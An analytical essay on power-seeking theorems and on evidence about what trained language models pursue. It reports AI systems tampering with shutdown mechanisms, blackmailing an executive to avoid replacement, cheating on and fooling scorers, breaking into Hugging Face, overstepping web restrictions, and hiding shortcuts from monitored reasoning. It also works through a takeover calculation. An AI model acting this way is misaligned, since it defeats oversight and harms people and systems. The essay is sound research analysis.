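Tarsney argues that survival usually extends an agent's options in every direction. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery, and with some idealization, an agent that survives could get the same lottery by doing nothing. An agent that gets free information can always ignore it. Money, energy and computing power may also extend an agent's options in every direction, though he considers this a bigger idealization.

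The argument about survival treats being shut down and staying on but doing nothing as the same outcome. In Gallow's model, these outcomes are always different worlds, so two different acts never have a lottery in common and Tarsney's first two comparisons never apply. In Turner's webcam example, the tendency to survive disappeared once goals could depend on actions. If an agent has learned to value complying with shutdown requests, staying on and doing nothing won't satisfy that goal. Tarsney's proof is still valid for such an agent, but survival no longer gives it everything that shutdown would.

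### When neither option gives more power

Most choices close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what random agents choose. His proof compares two situations that give an agent different kinds of control over ten outcomes. In the first, the agent can eliminate one outcome and make the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 25 percent and leave the other nine at about 8 percent each.

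| What the agent wants | Value of eliminating one outcome | Value of promoting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one bad outcome | 1 | 0.92 |
| To reach one good outcome | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that likes most outcomes wants to avoid the few it dislikes, while an agent that dislikes most outcomes wants a better chance of the few it likes. Drawing utilities at random can produce almost all agents of one kind, even if no particular outcome is more likely than another to get a high utility. So we can't predict which situation a random agent will choose without knowing more about the distribution its utilities are drawn from.

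The ranking becomes useful again when an agent can gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing else can be worth more to any agent, and Tarsney shows that near-absolute power is almost as valuable. He therefore expects the theory to predict more about agents that could realistically dominate the world than about agents with many powerful rivals, for whom seeking power would involve risks and sacrifices.

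An agent can have even absolute power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. Each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents that want different things and won't defer to each other are more likely to have to compete for power, but Tarsney leaves the conditions for this to future work.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite both philosophers in a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, and treat the strength of the convergence argument as unsettled. They suggest strengthening it by assuming more about an agent's circumstances. A desire for self-preservation would be more likely to lead to catastrophe if people regularly destroyed AI systems, replaced them and frustrated their goals. This approach seems more promising than proposing another neutral distribution over goals, but it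 makes the conclusion depend on how people treat AI systems.

### What each model assumes about goals

| Result | Assumption about goals | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit theorems | Rewards depend on states, and every permutation counts equally | A majority for the larger set if it contains copies of the smaller |
| Gallow's biases | Values of whole histories are independent and symmetric, and sometimes normal | Probabilities for particular choices |
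| Tarsney's result for power that grows in every direction | The agent isn't indifferent | A preference that every such agent shares |
| Tarsney's results for permuted copies | Every permutation is equally likely | At least even odds of choosing more power |

Gallow's stronger assumptions let him calculate probabilities, but the results change greatly if similar worlds have similar values. Tarsney's permuted comparisons rely on equal weights, as the orbit theorems do. His result for power that grows in every direction doesn't need equal weights, but it applies to few real choices. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls power-seeking "proven or measured" in the settings where researchers can currently prove or measure it, but acknowledges that the theorems describe tendencies across goals, not any fixed agent. For a fixed agent, only a result that holds for every goal would count as proof.

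### Goals that can be satisfied

Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no use for advanced technology or a stockpile of resources, and stopping to acquire them would delay the delivery. By contrast, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible can always use more resources.

Power can still be useful to an agent whose goal can be fully satisfied. Suppose an agent wants milk delivered, the milk has a 99 percent chance of arriving, and extra power would raise this to 99.9 percent. The agent should take the power if doing so has no downside, such as delay. But it should accept at most about a 0.9 percent risk of complete failure in exchange for the power.

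The next table extends this to random goals. The calculation is new, but Tarsney recommends this kind, in which seeking power might fail. An agent can accept an ordinary outcome or try to gain near-absolute power. If it succeeds, it gets its favourite of a vast number of outcomes, worth 1, and if it fails, it gets the worst, worth 0. It tries if its chance of success is greater than the value of the ordinary outcome.

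| Average value of an outcome | Agents that try with a 10% chance of success | Agents that try with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (easy to please) | One in a billion | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.1 (hard to please) | 61% | 99.8% |

Values in the three rows fall below x with probability x⁹, x and 1 − (1 − x)⁹, respectively. Each distribution applies equally to every outcome, so λ is 1 in all three rows, yet the share of agents that gamble on power ranges from almost none to most. That share also depends on what failure leads to. If failure led to another ordinary outcome instead of the worst one, the share in the middle row would rise from 10 percent to 55 percent.

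To predict whether a trained agent would take such a gamble, we therefore need to know how much better it thinks things could be. An agent that wants as much of something as possible will usually see a lot of room for improvement, because any ordinary outcome falls far short of what it could make with the world's resources. Many everyday tasks, such as delivering milk, leave little room for improvement once they are done.

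### Many goals weighed together

As in the orbit theorems, utility here combines everything an agent cares about, so an agent with several goals can still seek power, depending on how it trades them off. Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to comparing such agents to states, which seek power but may also care at least modestly about people in other countries.

An agent that cares modestly about people keeping control of their future may still take over if another of its goals has no limit. Suppose it gets one point for each unit it produces and loses 500 points if people lose control. It produces 10 units now, and taking over would let it produce 10,000. The extra 9,990 points outweigh the penalty, so it takes over. But if only the first 20 units count, taking over adds at most 10 points, which is less than the penalty, so the agent leaves people in control.

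Thorstad uses "rapid swamping" for the case where an agent values some achievable goal so strongly that it outweighs the harm of disempowering people, and "catastrophic underweighting" for the case where the agent cares too little about that harm. He argues that anyone predicting catastrophe must explain why training would produce errors this large, since misalignment also includes small errors, such as valuing green tea slightly too much.

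Some agents might refuse certain actions whatever the result. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that safety will depend heavily on motivations like these. Tarsney leaves them to future work, but suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to seeking power is as likely as an attraction to it. That is hard to accept for a trained system, because developers who try to shape its attitude to power will usually aim for aversion.

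## What objectives do today's language models have?

Today's language models seem to have a mixture of objectives learned from human writing, people's ratings and training tasks. Nobody has extracted a complete objective from a model, so the evidence comes from models' choices in tests and their behavior as agents. Most of it suggests preferences that resemble people's, a strong tendency to finish the task, or a goal tied to the score. Very little of it suggests that a model's objectives are a random draw from all the goals it could have had. The models can still be unsafe, because an agent that pursues a high score can have reasons to gain access to other systems or hide what it did.

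### Could a model easily have had rearranged values?

Thorstad makes the strongest case that trained objectives will resemble human ones. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of someone who likes robbery and hates helping. Thorstad doesn't think he came close to being that person, and he thinks the same would be true if he had been born to different parents and raised differently.

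If he could also blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500), there would be 24 ways to arrange the four values, and helping would come first in only six. Adding these crimes wouldn't change his character, because the number of crimes available to him played almost no part in how he came by his values.

Thorstad makes a similar point about an agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything in the two rooms at 2 or less. Most rearrangements of those values would make the agent prefer a room to shutdown. But if the agent can learn values and trains in reasonably well-chosen surroundings, it doesn't need to be a perfect moral learner to conclude that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity.

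This is a good argument against treating every arrangement as equally likely. It is a weaker argument that models will accept shutdown, because decent people don't want to die either. A model could learn what people want from an AI system, which includes stopping when asked. It could also learn to want for itself what people want for themselves, which includes staying alive and having some influence. Thorstad's argument requires the first, but a model that learns by imitating people may also learn some of the second.

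He also told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could tell what people would think of the plan. A common assumption in older arguments about badly specified goals was that a machine could not do this. But an agent with bad values could give the same answer, and a reply to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a model would do during a long task.

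Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing values with faces. One old worry is that leaving a single ingredient, such as boredom, out of a description of human values would lead to a terrible future. A face without a nose would also be terrible, but image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. Grace suggests that systems which learn values from many examples may also end up close enough, unless they only pretend to have the values that training was meant to give them.

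The comparison leaves out how an agent uses its values. An image generator produces typical faces, but an agent may search for the action that ranks highest according to its values. A small error in those values that never shows up in typical cases could then matter a lot, because a wide search is likely to find the cases where the error is largest.

### Do models pursue a single goal?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, doubts that models have the kind of goal that the worry about power-seeking requires. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he responds to an argument based on how models are trained, rather than on counting reward functions as the theorems do. According to this argument, a model trained on many different tasks will learn that power helps with most of them, and will then apply this lesson to the real world.

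Amodei replied in January 2026 that this argument assumes a model has one narrow goal and works out everything else from it. He says Anthropic's research has found that models are much more complicated. They inherit many humanlike motivations, or "personas", from their training text, and later training is thought to select among these more than it creates a new goal. Training can also teach a model how to carry out a task. A coding model might explain why controlling more computers would help it finish a program and still just write the program, because that is how it learned to work.

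A critic in *On the Adolescence of Technology* objects that single-mindedness is "a carefully argued conclusion" rather than a hidden assumption. An agent with several goals can behave almost as if it had one, because extra resources may stop being useful for some goals sooner than for others. Suppose an agent gets 1 − 1/x points from x units of one good and 1 − 1/y² points from y units of another, and both goods cost the same per unit. To maximize its points, it should spend 11 percent of its budget on the second good if it can afford about 1,100 units in total, but only about 1 percent if it can afford a million.

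The agent in this example still makes a hundred times as much of the second good as it did when it was poorer. So the objection shows that a rich agent would devote nearly all its resources to one goal, but not that its other goals would suffer. Those goals suffer if they conflict with gathering the resources, as the goal of keeping people in control of their future might.

Amodei argues that some of models' strange behaviour will be persistent and focused, and that some of that behaviour will be destructive. Models are trained on many stories in which AI systems rebel, which could affect how they expect themselves to behave. A model could also seek power because it had a power-hungry personality, without needing power for any other goal. If he is right, objectives that come from human writing are a reason to doubt the theorems, but they are also a source of danger.

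### What each kind of training rewards

Developers usually train a language model in several ways, and each one pushes behaviour in a different direction.

| Training | What the model learns to do | What else this can encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on human text | Predict the next piece of text | Imitating any kind of writer or character |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Give answers that people rate highly | Flattery and other things that raters like |
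| Reinforcement learning on task outcomes | Get a result that passes a check | Persistence, and tricks that fool the check |

In pretraining, the model has to continue texts by doctors, thieves and novelists, so it learns to imitate many people with different aims. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training adjusts the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will prefer. In training on outcomes, the model might write a program and get a reward if the program passes its tests, without anyone having to approve of how it got there. Of the three, training on outcomes most closely resembles the theorems' setting, and Turner exempts it from his later doubts about the theorems.

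An experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025 shows how these influences can combine. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the researchers used real coding environments from Claude's development. The model learned to cheat on its tasks, then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do these things.

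A goal of getting a high score explains the cheating but not the wider misbehaviour. In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. This fits Amodei's account better than a simple goal of reward. A model that cheats when it knows it shouldn't may learn to act like the kind of character who would do that, and in human writing such characters tend to misbehave in other ways too.

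### What do models choose when asked?

Researchers can also try to infer a model's preferences from its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as answers. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

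They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ turns its input into a probability using the normal distribution. If x's average utility is 1 higher and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

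These numbers predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled sets of three formed a cycle, compared with the 25 percent expected from choosing at random within each pair. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

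An agent with random utilities would also avoid cycles, so consistent preferences alone aren't evidence against a random draw. The more useful result is that larger models had increasingly similar utilities, even across model families. If each model had drawn its utilities for 500 outcomes independently, the correlation between any two models would almost always be within 0.1 of zero. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes from overlapping pretraining data.

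These preferences are partly reassuring. The researchers scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI system. Models moderately favoured outcomes that gave them power without coercion, and this preference did not change with model size. Larger models were strongly averse to coercive power, with exceptions. Human morality distinguishes between coercive and non-coercive power, but the theorems count only the options that power makes available.

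Less reassuringly, larger language models were less willing to accept changes to their values, especially large changes. Gallow's model predicts this kind of bias for agents with random desires, but people also dislike the idea of having their deepest values reversed. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the models stated these preferences but did not resist any change.

GPT-4o also appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. These exchange rates need careful interpretation because they depend on how the researchers modelled utility. They assumed that the utility of N lives is a × ln(N) + b, with a and b fitted separately for each country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e^(d/a), where d is the difference in b. A ten-to-one rate can therefore mean that the model strongly favours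 one country, or only that it slightly favours that country and its preferences depend little on the number of lives. The model also couldn't answer that the lives were equally valuable.

Some researchers doubt that answers like these reveal stable preferences. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that language models' answers to questions about cultural values varied a lot with the presentation of the questions. Mazeika and colleagues partly address this by presenting the options in both orders and averaging the results, so a model that always answers "A" is counted as indifferent. But this reveals little about how the model would choose in a different kind of task, so their results are better evidence of shared tendencies than of a goal that controls everything a model does.

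Inverse reinforcement learning takes the same approach to behaviour in general, looking for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour a good choice. Joselowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied it to small language models that RLHF had made less toxic. The reward functions they recovered predicted human preferences with up to about 80 percent accuracy. So RLHF had made the models' behaviour recognizably reflect what people wanted, at least for one simple objective that the researchers already knew. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so the method alone cannot show which one a model would follow when it first had a real chance to avoid shutdown.

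### Tests of shutdown

Researchers have directly tested whether models resist shutdown, though in artificial settings. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade Research gave models a series of easy maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some models tampered with the shutdown mechanism so they could continue. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 early runs when its instructions didn't mention allowing shutdown, but in only 7 of 100 when it was told to allow shutdown.

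Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), at Google DeepMind, then examined the same test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning often referred to the need to complete its tasks. When the researchers stated clearly that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all stopped interfering.

This suggests that these models were taking one instruction too far. An agent with a strong goal of its own to keep running would have had the same reason to interfere after the clarification as before it. The theorems don't add much to this explanation, since an agent can't finish its task if it is shut down.

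In later tests by Palisade, some models still interfered with shutdown despite explicit orders not to, at rates of up to 97 percent in some versions of the test. Models also interfered more when the prompt encouraged them to think about self-preservation. Oddly, they were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it came from the system prompt than from the user, even though the system prompt is where developers put standing instructions. Training on task outcomes could explain the interference, since a model that stops early usually gets no reward, but the tests don't establish the cause.

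### Blackmail and other harmful choices

Tests of harmful behaviour under pressure have produced worse results. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) gave 16 models control of email accounts at fictional companies. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of this scenario, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. Telling models not to behave this way made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it.

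A model with almost any random goal might also resist being replaced, so we can't infer the motive's source from the blackmail rate alone. Anthropic later investigated, and Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports its conclusion that the original source was online text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The company also said it had completely removed the behaviour from newer models. If Anthropic is right about the source, the models were playing a familiar character when they threatened the executive. Their motive would then be human-like in the sense that people had written about it, although it was far from what people want.

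Models can recognize the tests, which makes it difficult to tell how well the problem has been fixed. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 7 percent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic withheld full results from its scenarios for the later Claude Haiku 4.5, according to its report on the model, as quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. The model had often remarked that the scenarios were tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

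Anthropic has since published case studies of four other failures, in which models altered records, hid a change to some code, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person acting on their behalf. Their apparent motives included protecting another model and influencing an evaluation. Protecting another model is an odd result for a goal tied to the model's own score, though such loyalty is common in human stories. Like the blackmail scenarios, these case studies show that models can behave this way, but not how often they do in ordinary use.

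### The agents that studied their scorer

The clearest evidence of a goal tied to a score comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour and describe their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

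OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They soon found a way to produce the expected answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they got them, so most of their joint work was aimed at fooling the scorer. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

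Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage. She told Axios that the agents' obsessive, detailed attention to the scorer had surprised even her (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). A randomly drawn goal is unlikely to explain this attention, since very few arbitrary goals would make the details of a scoring system so important. A goal close to human preferences is also unlikely to explain the agents' behavior, because some of them recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

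But the agents were pursuing what they believed would earn a passing score, rather than simply maximizing the reward that OpenAI's system would actually give them. The check they feared apparently did not exist, so they could have passed with the answers they already had. Some also risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments so that other agents could learn something. An agent that valued only its own score would have had no reason to do that, so these agents may have valued the whole group's success or copied the way people work in teams.

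This behaviour matters to the debate about the theorems because the agents sought access, information and helpers to achieve a narrow goal, as arguments about instrumental convergence predict. But we can explain it without assuming random goals. We would expect training on outcomes to produce the goal they had, and access, information and helpers were useful for achieving it because the legitimate route was blocked.

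Greenblatt, another of the investigators, adds in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, even though they worked hard to disguise their cheating. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent. Without knowing how many agents ran on each model, we can't tell from these figures whether training had made one model more inclined to cheat. At least one agent refused to take part, and its reasoning, quoted in the online discussion of the *Brief independent investigation*, described the activity as malicious.

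Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour that went so far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals of its own. The distinction is useful, but a goal can cause harm without being malicious. The investigation was limited to six days at OpenAI and part of a longer series of events, and the team relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

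### Overstepping on real websites

The incidents at Anthropic look more like Claude following instructions too far. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) described cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or got around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met an obstacle and worked around it when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the effects minimal and the cases much less serious than the security incidents it had reported earlier that year.

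Claude gained access it shouldn't have had in several of these cases, but there is little sign that it was trying to get access for later use. It seems to have been trying to finish its task. A goal that gives weight to the user's task and too little weight to other people's rules would produce this behaviour. Such a goal departs from human preferences, but much less than most rearrangements of those preferences would. Many people also ignore restrictions that keep them from finishing a job.

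IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a case that fits none of the usual categories well. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and leaving the name and contact fields empty. The tip gave the model no power or obvious advantage. The simplest explanation is that the model completed the form the way a member of the public might. Pretraining makes that kind of imitation easy, and the explanation doesn't require the model to have had a goal concerning the homicide.

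The more serious incidents involved a false belief about the situation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports on four models that attacked or interfered with real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the internet. Attacking targets was part of the exercise, so a model could do real damage while pursuing the objective its evaluators had given it. These cases are poor evidence that training produced a dangerous goal, and better evidence that a model's objective may not protect anyone if it depends on the model correctly judging what is real.

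Anthropic drew a similar distinction in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released to a limited group of customers. The company didn't believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, but had seen it take misaligned actions to complete its tasks. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the judgement that the model lacked such goals, although it also published evidence of the misaligned actions.

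### Can we trust what models write about their motives?

Google's results for its Gemini 4 Argon model are also mixed. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. An agent that wanted power for almost any purpose would have had a reason to weaken the monitoring if it thought it could get away with it. In rare cases during training, however, the model tried to game its grading. This suggests a goal tied to the score in those cases, but not a general tendency to escape control. As with the blackmail tests, good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested.

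The same report describes a training accident that affects how we should read much of the other evidence. Google had applied a shortcut-taking penalty to the reasoning that a model wrote before answering. The model then openly discussed 61 percent fewer shortcuts, but the share of available shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack identified the agents' motives mainly from their written reasoning, as did the researchers who studied Gemini's response to shutdown. Such reasoning is probably informative when training has put no pressure on it, and thousands of messages about a scorer are hard to dismiss when the agents' actions match them. But a model that has learned to leave its shortcuts out of its reasoning could leave out other motives too. Finding no written plan to gain power is therefore weaker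 evidence about a model's motives than finding so many written plans to pass a test.

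## What do the theorems' authors now think they show?

Turner still thinks the theorems are correct, but since 2022 he has come to believe that we can infer very little from them about how trained AI systems will behave. He has given two main reasons, which people often confuse. The reward used in training need not become the agent's goal, and we can't learn which goals training will produce by counting the possible ones. Krakovna, who built on his work, still accepts more of it than he does.

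### Turner's first doubts

Turner (2022) wrote in the summary of his dissertation, submitted in June 2022, that most goals an agent could have conflict with people's goals, and that his theorems therefore suggested the agent "would very probably resist correction". Within weeks, looking back on his doctorate, he wished he had stopped working on power-seeking sooner.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had already argued against the theorems in an online discussion with him. Ngo said that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and would need unlimited computing power, so studying it could mislead people about trained agents. As an example, he said he knew almost nothing about optimal play in StarCraft but could still say that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, wasn't going to take over the world.

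Turner defended optimal policies as a simplified model. He also argued that an imperfect but intelligent agent should be able to see that it could achieve most goals better by staying switched on. He later added a note saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that ignoring him had been a serious error.

### Why reward need not become the goal

Turner set out his new view in *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay from July 2022. It concerns policy-gradient training, which makes actions more likely if they led to high reward. The simplest version, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. After each action it changes the network's parameters θ by

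α × R × ∇ log π(a | s),

where α is the learning rate, R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in state s. The last part of the formula, beginning with ∇, is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely.

Suppose a robot is equally likely to pick up a can or ignore it, with one adjustable score for each action and a learning rate of 0.1. If it picks up the can and gets a reward of 1, the probability that it picks up the can next time rises from 50 percent to 52.5 percent. A reward of 10 would raise it to 73 percent, and so would a reward of 1 with a learning rate ten times as high. The reward only sets the size of the change, so the network doesn't need to represent it, let alone have it as a goal. Newer methods such as PPO replace the reward with a measure of how much better the result was than expected, but that number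 plays the same role.

In one of Turner's examples, a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever the network was computing when it acted, which was probably about rubbish. If the room's walls were blue, nobody would expect the robot to learn to pursue blue walls, and Turner asks why we should expect it to pursue reward.

Training selects agents that get high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded object is the only red thing in the environment, an agent that seeks red things will score as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their main aim. This shows that training doesn't have to produce reward-seekers, but to argue that it is unlikely to, Turner relies on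 a more speculative story about which thoughts come first.

He also addresses proofs that some learning algorithms eventually reach an optimal policy. These proofs assume that the agent explores thoroughly, but a real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself. We therefore can't use them to argue that training will end in the optimal policies that the 2021 theorems describe.

Turner still uses instrumental convergence, however, to explain why the robot wouldn't press the button itself. A robot that cares about putting rubbish away can foresee that pressing the button would change what it cares about and lead it to put less rubbish away, so it leaves the button alone. Turner says the same reasoning applies to most goals an agent could learn. Quintin Pope, who helped develop the argument, adds in a footnote that the robot might still want control of the button, to stop anyone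 from changing its values. That would be power-seeking, though not for the sake of reward. So Turner rejects the theorems' treatment of reward but keeps the informal idea that the theorems were meant to formalize.

### From "practically irrelevant" to thoughts of retraction

Turner's later statements were harsher. In May 2023 he added a note to his 2021 post about the agent with the webcam, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". His reasons were that reward functions are not goals and real policies are not optimal. He was less critical of the sequel he wrote with Tadepalli, which no longer assumed optimality and, he thought, treated reward more realistically. In a footnote to that paper, they had already acknowledged that calling reward a goal was imprecise.

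By March 2024, Turner was criticizing the sequel too. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a memo he had written for a retreat, repeats the comparison between counting schemers and counting networks that overfit. In a footnote to that passage, he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and names both papers as examples. He also writes that the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving the theorems.

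In October 2024 he described himself as conflicted: he was proud of the 281 theorems in his dissertation, but thought the papers showed the "brash, loud confusion" of online AI safety discussion around 2018. He wrote that he sometimes fantasized about retracting the 2021 paper so that it would stop misleading people into thinking optimal policies help forecast what reinforcement learning will produce. He has not retracted it, and he left these remarks on his research page when he updated it in March 2026.

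The kind of AI developers built also affected Turner's judgement. He had expected advanced AI to come from robots and from agents competing in simulated games, but developers instead built systems that first learned language and human concepts. He now finds it hard to imagine that a robot based on such a system would understand that someone wanted a clean room and still break the vases to clean it faster.

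### Two objections that need different answers

The claim that reward is not the goal and the claim that goals don't follow the theorems' count are independent.

Suppose developers reward a robot for putting rubbish away and it comes to care about tidy floors. A theorem about the training reward would then not describe what the robot cares about. We could apply the theorem to the goal of tidy floors instead, but we would still need to know how likely training was to produce that goal. If the robot cares about exactly what its developers rewarded, Turner's objection about reward no longer applies. But the developers chose that reward for a reason, so we still can't treat it as a random member of its orbit.

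| Objection | What it undermines | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is not the goal | Using a theorem about the training reward to predict what the agent pursues | Applying the theorem to the goal the agent learned |
| Goals don't follow the count | Moving from "most goals" to "probably" | Evidence about which goals training produces |

In his 2023 note and 2024 reflection, Turner mostly makes the first objection and the complaint about optimality. He makes the second objection in his footnote about irrelevant counting, and Thorstad makes it too. Krakovna and Kramár's theorem partly avoids the first objection, because it concerns goals that fit the agent's behaviour and doesn't require the agent to want the training reward itself. But it weights all those goals equally, so the second objection applies in full.

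In the note conceding that Ngo was right, Turner added that the theorems do "say interesting things" about internal utility functions, meaning the values an agent assigns to outcomes, described in its own concepts, when it plans. This answers the objection about reward but leaves open how likely each internal utility function is, and we would need to know that to use the theorems to predict what a trained planner will probably do.

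Some agents may not have a single internal utility function either. In 2022 Turner and Pope proposed shard theory, which holds that a trained network contains many goals, or "shards", that different situations activate. For example, a person may care more about a friend when the friend is in the room. Turner and his collaborators later looked for such goals in a small network that steered a mouse through mazes, and found several. They could often send the mouse to a location of their choice by changing one number inside the network. This is an example of retargeting, but it worked on one part of a network with several competing goals. The theorems would apply more directly to a network that ranked every outcome on one scale.

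Turner also still worries about AI seeking power. In a 2025 talk at his old college, he put the chance of human extinction from advanced AI at 10 percent or more, calling this a gut feeling. He argued informally that a superintelligent system whose goals conflicted with people's would do best by stopping people from getting in its way. He also said he didn't think it was hard, as a matter of computer science, to make an AI system prioritize the goals its developers intended. He said his dissertation's answer to whether such systems would try to overthrow human order was that it depends on how the machine makes decisions, which is a much weaker claim than "very probably".

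### The exception for agents trained on outcomes

The 2024 memo makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. Turner says that it leaves out systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents. He disputes the claim that pretraining followed by light RLHF will produce a schemer even if nobody trains the system to pursue goals. He is still worried about other dangers, including people turning models into agents and giving them large projects, misuse by governments, and the concentration of power in automated systems.

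A reader asked Turner about a different kind of training, in which developers spend an extremely long time rewarding a powerful system for outcomes, until it learns to pursue them in a wide variety of circumstances. Turner replied that this "could be a very bad idea" and added, "You train for agency, you might well get agency". He still didn't think it was obvious that the result would be catastrophic by default.

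Even in 2024, another commenter doubted that "light RLHF" described GPT-4 or Claude 3, which had probably received some training on whether their code worked. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 have had far more training of this kind, and OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 how intently such systems can study a scorer. The memo's reassurance about power-seeking therefore doesn't extend to today's agents.

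This exception doesn't restore the case for applying the theorems, though. Turner's concern is that training on outcomes directly rewards pursuing them, and that doesn't depend on how many reward functions favour staying on. Such training does make one part of the theorems' model more realistic, because it can produce agents that plan further ahead and pursue results more consistently. But it also gives us more reason to expect particular goals, such as finishing the task or passing the check, instead of counting all goals equally.

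### Do these models want reward?

Many people took cheating by recent models as proof that Turner's 2022 essay was wrong. He answered them in December 2025 in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. Turner calls it specification gaming when a model satisfies a test in an unintended way, such as by writing the expected answers into its program. A reward optimizer, in his sense, would reliably choose reward over doing the task if it could have only one. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually encouraged Claude to tamper with its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

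He nevertheless considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, for three reasons:

1. Models read during pretraining that clever AI systems pursue reward, and may come to act that way.
2. Developers could probably make a language model prioritize reward just by telling it to or by training it to.
3. Models already understand what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it.

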